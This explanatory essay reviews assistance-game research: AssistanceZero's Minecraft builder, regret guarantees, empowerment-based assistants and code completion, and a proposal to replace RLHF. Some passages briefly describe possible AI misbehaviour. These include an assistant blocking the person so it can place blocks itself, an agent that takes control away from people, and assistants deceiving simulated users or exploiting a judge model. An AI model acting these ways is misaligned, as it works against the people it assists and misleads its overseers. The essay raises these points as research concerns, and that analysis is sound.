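The framework does allow a reward function that depends on which other meals were available, and this would explain the circular choices perfectly. But it would not help the agent decide which meal to serve when all three are on offer, because she has never faced that choice. In general, letting a reward function vary more freely with circumstances reduces what the agent can infer from it about new ones.

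One defence of modelling a person with a utility function is that the function need only be a useful approximation. A person looking for a folder or cooking a particular dish usually has a clear enough goal, and the assistants that Fern and colleagues built did save people work. This is a good defence of assistants with narrow tasks, but it is weaker for an agent meant to learn everything a person values, because conflicts and gaps in her preferences are then more likely to matter.

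Reward-maximising agents face the same criticism, since they too reduce what a person wants to a single reward function. If the person has no fixed scale of values, the assistive agent has the one practical advantage that she can still object while it works. This helps only if the agent's model of her treats her objections as more than noise.

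## Testing the difference in larger environments

Earlier assistance games had about ten candidate rewards, so an agent could apply Bayes' rule to each one. The building game in *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400 possible goals, far more than any computer could list, so an agent has to approximate both its belief about the goal and its planning. Because the proof that assistance is never worse assumed that both were exact, only experiments can show how much of the advantage remains when they are approximated.

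### A house that only the builder can see

In the game, a person builds a house with an assistant's help in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each holds one of ten block types, counting air. At each step, either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. This makes more than 20,000 actions, though the rules allow only a few at any moment. The person can see the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the site and everything the person does, but not the blueprint, and the two cannot talk.

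The houses come from an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of them back for testing. The shared reward for each step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where θ is the blueprint, s and s′ are the site before and after the step, and d is the smallest number of blocks anyone would have to place or break to finish the house. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but its description matches this version.) A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so a block that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1.

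This reward gives the assistant a reason to watch the person before building. If the assistant estimates a 40 per cent chance that a wall needs another row of ten blocks, building the row immediately has an expected reward of 10 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −2. If the person is about to either start the row or leave it out, the assistant can wait for her to place the first block and then add the other nine, for an expected reward of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6.

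### Simulating the builder

Training an assistant takes far more games than people could play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated builder. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The researchers then compared eight models of human behaviour.

Two of these models learned by reinforcement learning to build the house for the highest reward. One used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, with added randomness that makes the builder roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. Three models imitated the recorded players, each using a different part of the recordings. The last three started from the imitators' predictions and used a search to look for actions that were both human-like and rewarding. The table gives the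 results for the two reward-seeking models and the best model of each other kind:

| Builder | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is a cross entropy, which rises as a model gives less probability to what people really did. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, an error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave people's actions a probability of about 15 per cent, and an error of 12.23 means a probability of about five in a million. The nearly rational builder, the larger-scale counterpart of the model in most small assistance games, therefore predicted real players very poorly. The imitator predicted people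 best, but its small mistakes accumulated, so it built too slowly. The imitator with search was almost as accurate and built at a human pace.

The poorer human models also produced worse assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight builders and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with the two reward-seeking builders did worst, and those trained with builders that combined imitation with search did best.

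### Why trial and error builds almost nothing

Holding the builder's behaviour fixed turns the game into an assistance POMDP, which a general-purpose algorithm can try to solve. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, which is *model-free*, meaning that it doesn't predict the effects of actions. It tries actions and makes the more rewarding ones more likely. PPO easily learned to build a house when it had access to the blueprint, but built almost nothing when it didn't.

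An untrained assistant makes mostly wrong moves. Even at a spot that needs a block, an assistant that picks one of the nine solid types at random is right one time in nine, for an average reward of −7/9. It therefore learns early on mainly that placing and breaking blocks is bad, so it stops doing either. It then gets little chance to discover which blocks help.

The rest of its feedback is noisy. The shared reward also changes with the person's actions, which the assistant barely controls. A sensible guess about the house can lose a point if it is wrong, and the effects of a good decision may appear hundreds of steps later. PPO has to learn both what the person is building and how to help from this one signal.

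Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of settings. The best assistant built 7.2 per cent of the house, and the worst left the site further from the blueprint. The best was rewarded only for its own blocks, which reduced the noise but changed the objective. The researchers warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from placing a block so that it could place the block itself.

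### Planning with a predicted house

AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing actions, which PPO has to learn together. It adapts AlphaZero, which chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. In chess, the rules determine what each move does and who has won, but the assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct, so it has to predict both.

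A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: how promising each of the assistant's actions looks, how much reward is still to come, how likely each block type is at each location of the finished house, and how likely the person is to take each action next. The search uses them as follows:

1. It picks an assistant action a to explore after history h, choosing the one with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average result of trying a so far, π is the network's first impression of a, N(h) counts all the tries from h, and N(h, a) counts those that used a. The constant c sets how much the search favours actions it has tried less often.
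2. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and works out how the site would then look.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses: R̂ = Σ_θ p(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where h′ is the history with the imagined step added.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not explored. There the network estimates the reward still to come, and the search updates the averages for the actions that led there.

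After many such simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

The average in step 3 resembles the mean reward of an agent with a frozen belief, but it uses h′. The predicted house changes as the imagined person acts, so the search can show that waiting for the first block of a row is useful. With a frozen belief, the prediction would stay the same and the search would show no benefit from waiting.

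The network also makes the huge number of houses manageable by giving ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in all, instead of listing every house. The reward counts mistakes one location at a time, so these numbers are enough to estimate a block's value.

During training, the program that runs the game has access to the blueprint, so it can correct the network's predictions of the house as well as those of the person's actions. The first output learns to copy the search's choices, and the second learns from the rewards that followed. An extra penalty applies when the network's predictions move too far from its earlier ones, because the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently.

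Laidlaw and colleagues compared the methods over 1,000 games with new houses, using a simulated builder that only imitated people:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

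The simulated person finished more of the house with 42 fewer actions. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage did not come from extra computation on each move. Removing its memory of earlier steps mattered much more. In a separate test, the full system built 25 per cent of the house, while a version without that memory contributed nothing. That version's input still included every block and who had last worked at each location, but apparently not in a form it could use to work out the plan.

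### None of the rivals maximises an inferred reward

PPO had the same assistive objective as AssistanceZero, except in the versions that ignored the person's rewards, so its failure is a failure of training. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that resemble commercial products. The first, like a code-completion tool, predicts what the person will do next and does it for her when it is confident. It learned from 10,000 games by a simulated builder, with the blueprints removed. The second started from the first and then learned to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions. Copying good examples in this way, known as *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), is the usual first stage of RLHF. The simulated builder in this test was the imitator with search:

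| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert helper (SFT) | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the person 66 actions, while the other two saved four or five. The differences in how much of the house got finished are within the margin of error.

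Both rivals learned by imitation, and neither infers a reward function and maximises it, so the study does not directly compare assistive agents with reward-maximising ones. Laidlaw and colleagues left out full RLHF because people would have had to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are just movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. They add that SFT alone often comes close to RLHF in language models, but this doesn't show how RLHF would have performed in Minecraft.

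The assistants also had different amounts of practice. The SFT assistant had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise helping a simulated person repeatedly. To measure the value of continued learning directly, researchers could freeze AssistanceZero's predictions of the house after a set number of steps, let it keep planning with them, and see how far its score drops.

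### Sixteen people and their houses

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each person built one house five times. The first time was for practice, and the other four were alone, with AssistanceZero, with the SFT assistant and with an experienced human player. The order of these four varied, because people get faster at building a house they have built before. The participants did not know which assistant they had, and none of the assistants had seen the houses.

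People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 for the human player. The gap between the two AI assistants is large for such a small study. The comparison with building alone is weaker evidence, because significance is easier to reach in a one-sided test.

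The videos on the *AssistanceZero* project page show how the assistant acted when it was uncertain what the player wanted. When a player marked out the edge of a foundation, it began digging inside the line. After watching another player start a roof, it continued building it while the player worked elsewhere. In a third game, it built the stone walls one block too high. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped break the rest.

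The third case shows the difference between the two designs most clearly. An assistant with a frozen belief would still have predicted a block in that spot and had a reason to put it back. AssistanceZero learned to respond to corrections, without being programmed to, because a broken block is evidence about the blueprint.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The Minecraft results are not guaranteed to hold in any other game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives a guarantee, but for a much simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person acts once, the assistant responds once, and both then see their shared reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

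If the assistant can see the reward, which it usually can't, it knows how well each response worked. It can then learn by trial and error, without a belief about θ or a model of the human. To learn this way, a household robot would need the person to score its work every time.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

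The best pair is the pair of policies that, in hindsight, would have done best over all T rounds. One policy specifies how the person acts for each thing she might want, and the other specifies how the assistant responds to each of her actions. The fraction α is 1 − 1/e, the 63 per cent limit on efficient algorithms. If the best pair averages 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57 per round.

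Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this regret can be kept from growing faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, the shortfall per round shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance, she can use a string of actions to tell it which policy to adopt. Regret then grows only as fast as √T, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

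The assistant's policy is like the programming of a remote control. Each of the person's possible actions is a button, and the policy determines what it does. She presses whichever button gives her the most. Programming another button helps only when the existing ones serve her badly, so each new button adds less than it would have if fewer were already programmed. These diminishing returns make the problem manageable, because they allow efficient algorithms to get within a fixed fraction of the best choice.

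The person's algorithm plans for both players but rarely changes the plan. The assistant's algorithm has no access to the plan and must relearn its responses after each change. Their total regret is at most the regret of a single planner controlling both players, plus the regret added while the assistant relearns, plus a small term for the chance that the plan changes too many times.

#### What the guarantee assumes

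What the person wants can change every round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before play starts. Suppose she wants one of three dishes and has only two gestures to ask with. In hindsight, some pair of policies always gets her the right dish in at least two thirds of the rounds, by giving up on the dish she wanted least often. Each gesture can bring at most one dish with probability above 1/2, so there is always a dish that she gets no more than half the time she wants it. If an opponent can choose what she wants next after seeing all the earlier rounds, he can pick that dish every time. She and the assistant then do worse than the hindsight pair by at least 1/6 per round on average, however long they play.

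What people want next can depend on what the assistant did last, especially when they are still discovering what they like. The guarantee does not cover this dependence, which can arise even though people do not choose their preferences to defeat an assistant.

The theorem also assumes that the person follows her half of the algorithm, which involves solving an optimisation problem for both players. The assistant's half is easier to accept, since it needs only its list of actions and the rewards it sees. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave tasks with many steps towards one fixed goal, such as building a house, for later work. They measure performance against the best cooperating pair, so we can't tell from the theorem how an agent that stopped learning would compare.

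### Helping without inferring a reward

All the assistants that work out what a person wants can get it wrong. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed a way to avoid the inference. Their assistant tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, which measures how much she can affect the world by choosing different actions:

empowerment of state s = max over p(A) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of her actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much you learn about one by knowing the other. If each sequence always leads to the same state, this quantity is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach.

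In one example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too narrow for the person, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. Opening B and C gives her two possible destinations, or one bit of empowerment, and opening A and D as well does not increase it. The robot can therefore help her without guessing where she is going, whereas a robot that guessed wrong might open only the wrong door.

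Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a simulated grid world. Heavy blocks trap a person in a corner or at the centre of the grid, and only the assistant can move them. The table shows how often she reached her goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in the successful ones:

| Assistant | From a corner | From the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.4 steps) | 100% (2.6 steps) |
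| Infers the goal from two candidates, but the true one is missing | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |

The assistants that inferred goals updated their beliefs after every move, as an assistive agent would. They failed by putting a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited. Under the assistant's model of her, waiting gave it no new information, so neither moved again. If the assistant had taken her waiting as a sign that something was wrong, it might have broken the deadlock. When the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, however, inference was faster than empowerment. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two.

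In a user study, people steered a simulated lunar lander with an assistant's help. Empowerment was too slow to compute exactly, so the assistant instead used a measure of how widely the lander's final states varied across simulated flights. The assistant learned to stabilise the lander, and people landed successfully more often.

#### Measuring the control people actually use

Empowerment in its original form counts everything a person could do, including things she never would. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues instead use *effective empowerment*, which measures how much the person's actual choices affect the future:

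E[ Σ_t γ^t · I(a_H; s⁺ | s_t) ]

where a_H is her action at step t and s⁺ is a state some time later. Their network learns to predict the future twice, once knowing her action and once without it. The assistant earns a reward when knowing her action makes a big difference to the prediction.

Myers and colleagues prove that, when the agent looks far enough ahead, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the average reward a Boltzmann-rational person earns. High empowerment therefore guarantees her some reward. But the agent that maximises this lower bound may not be the one that maximises her reward, and the proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which real goals are not. For example, few arrangements of Minecraft blocks are houses, and an assistant that is designed to keep every arrangement within reach has little reason to prefer houses.

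They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated person who had learned from human play:

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The second column is the closest any of these larger experiments comes to testing a reward-maximising agent. But reward inference scored about the same as random actions in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the inference must have gone badly. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that a method would beat a reward-maximising agent that had inferred the reward correctly. The comparison also did not include an assistive agent that plans with a belief about the reward.

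The empowerment agent's objective does not include producing meals quickly, and its behaviour in the game reflected this. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it learned to wait for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then add one itself. Filling another pot that was nearly full might have produced a meal sooner, but the agent followed the person's lead because that gave her action more effect.

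Finishing a task can lower an empowerment agent's objective, because it can remove other options. In the first kitchen example, the second unit of bread finishes the sandwich but rules out the soup, so the agent has a reason to hold back even if the person wants the sandwich. Myers and colleagues recognise this problem and give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so gives up many possible holidays, a decision an assistant should not discourage. Someone also has to decide whose empowerment counts. Reversing the sign of the objective gives an agent that takes control away from people.

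#### Completing only the obvious code

Code-completion tools often start well and then write the wrong function. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used empowerment to teach a language model when to stop. The assistant can type predictable text for the programmer, because she isn't making much of a choice there, but it should let her choose when several continuations are plausible.

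Their method takes existing programs, cuts each one at a random point and trains the assistant to write the next stretch of it. That stretch is the longest one for which

−log₂ (probability that a language model gives to the stretch) < η

With η = 0.32, the stretch of text the assistant writes must have a probability above 80 per cent. If the next four tokens (words or parts of words) have probabilities of 95, 95, 90 and 60 per cent, the joint probability is 81 per cent for the first three and 49 per cent for all four, so the assistant learns to write three and stop. It learns this without ratings from people or a guess about what the program is for.

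Unpredictability is only loosely linked to empowerment. Predictable text always gives the programmer little influence over the future, but some unpredictable text does too. For example, the name she gives a variable may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competitive programming problems, with a 27-billion-parameter language model playing the programmer. With their method, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B more than doubled the share of problems solved, compared with the best alternative. But the model that played the programmer had also written the programs used to train this assistant.

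Eighteen people then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each. One used the new method and the other was an untrained model that could write at most 20 tokens at a time:

| | Empowerment | Untrained, short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

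Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy using the empowerment assistant more (p = 0.015). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. The assistant had η = 4, so it could write anything with a joint probability above about 6 per cent, a much looser limit than in the simulations. People evidently preferred an assistant that interrupted them less, but the study does not show that they would have preferred the empowerment assistant to one that inferred what they wanted. All the problems were programming puzzles, and Ellis and colleagues say that a better estimate of what is predictable may be needed for ordinary code.

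This approach resembles that of the Minecraft assistant that predicted the person's next action, acted only when confident, and built 2 per cent of the house. Completing obvious steps saves effort when much of a task is routine, as in programming, but in Minecraft most of the possible savings came from working out a plan that the person had not yet revealed.

### What training leaves open

Rohin Shah considers assistance games a good account of how an AI system should behave. He has mostly stopped working on them because he expects advanced AI to come from training very large neural networks, and the theory does not include a method for training a network to reason like an assistive agent.

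Training searches a vast range of possible programs for one that does well on the training examples. That program then makes the decisions, but training has constrained only its behaviour on those examples, and many different programs would do equally well on them. Some track their uncertainty about a person and reduce it by observing her, while others rely on habits that happen to give the same results. In an unfamiliar situation, the second kind might not be uncertain at all.

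The Minecraft assistant's digging could come from either kind of program. It may infer that the person is making a foundation, or it may have learned that people who mark out a rectangle want a hole inside it. Testing the assistant with someone who is marking out a flower bed would distinguish the two. The test houses could not distinguish them because, although new to the assistant, they came from the same collection as the training houses.

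AssistanceZero partly answers the objection. Shah has said he would be much keener on assistance games if advanced AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, and AssistanceZero's programmers wrote a search that averages over possible houses. But the probabilities in that average come from a trained network. If the network assigns 99 per cent probability to the wrong house, the search will give that house nearly all the weight. The version that played just as well with its search turned off does not explicitly average over houses when it acts.

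The same objection applies to the reward-maximising design, because a network trained to maximise an inferred reward may pursue something else in new situations. The objection is therefore not a reason to prefer that design, but it does mean that the choice of objective determines less of a trained system's behaviour than of an ideal agent's.

#### A proposal for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues still think assistance games could replace RLHF in training chatbots. In *AssistanceZero* they outline a game in which the messages are the actions and θ is a written description of a task. Developers would collect many such descriptions. For each one, a language model would play a person with that task, and the assistant would talk to it without seeing the description. Another model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For coding, θ could instead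 be a set of tests that the finished program must pass.

The score would depend on the whole conversation, so the assistant would gain by asking a question early if the answer improved the final result. It would also gain less by deceiving the simulated user. If it persuaded the user that a broken program worked, the judge could still mark it down. In the coding version, hidden tests would reward it for fixing bugs that the user had not noticed.

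These are better incentives than a rater's approval of a single reply, but Shah's objection still applies. The assistant would learn from simulated people whose tasks come from a list, and the procedure doesn't test how it reasons about a real person whose task isn't on that list. The judge is also a trained model, so the assistant could learn to exploit its mistakes.

The conversational assistance game of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues has much the same structure, but their method, REVOIR, involves no training. They argue that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, cannot handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. REVOIR uses an explicit list of possible intents, which makes the uncertainty visible and ensures that it affects the decision, although a language model still writes the list and estimates how likely each intent is.
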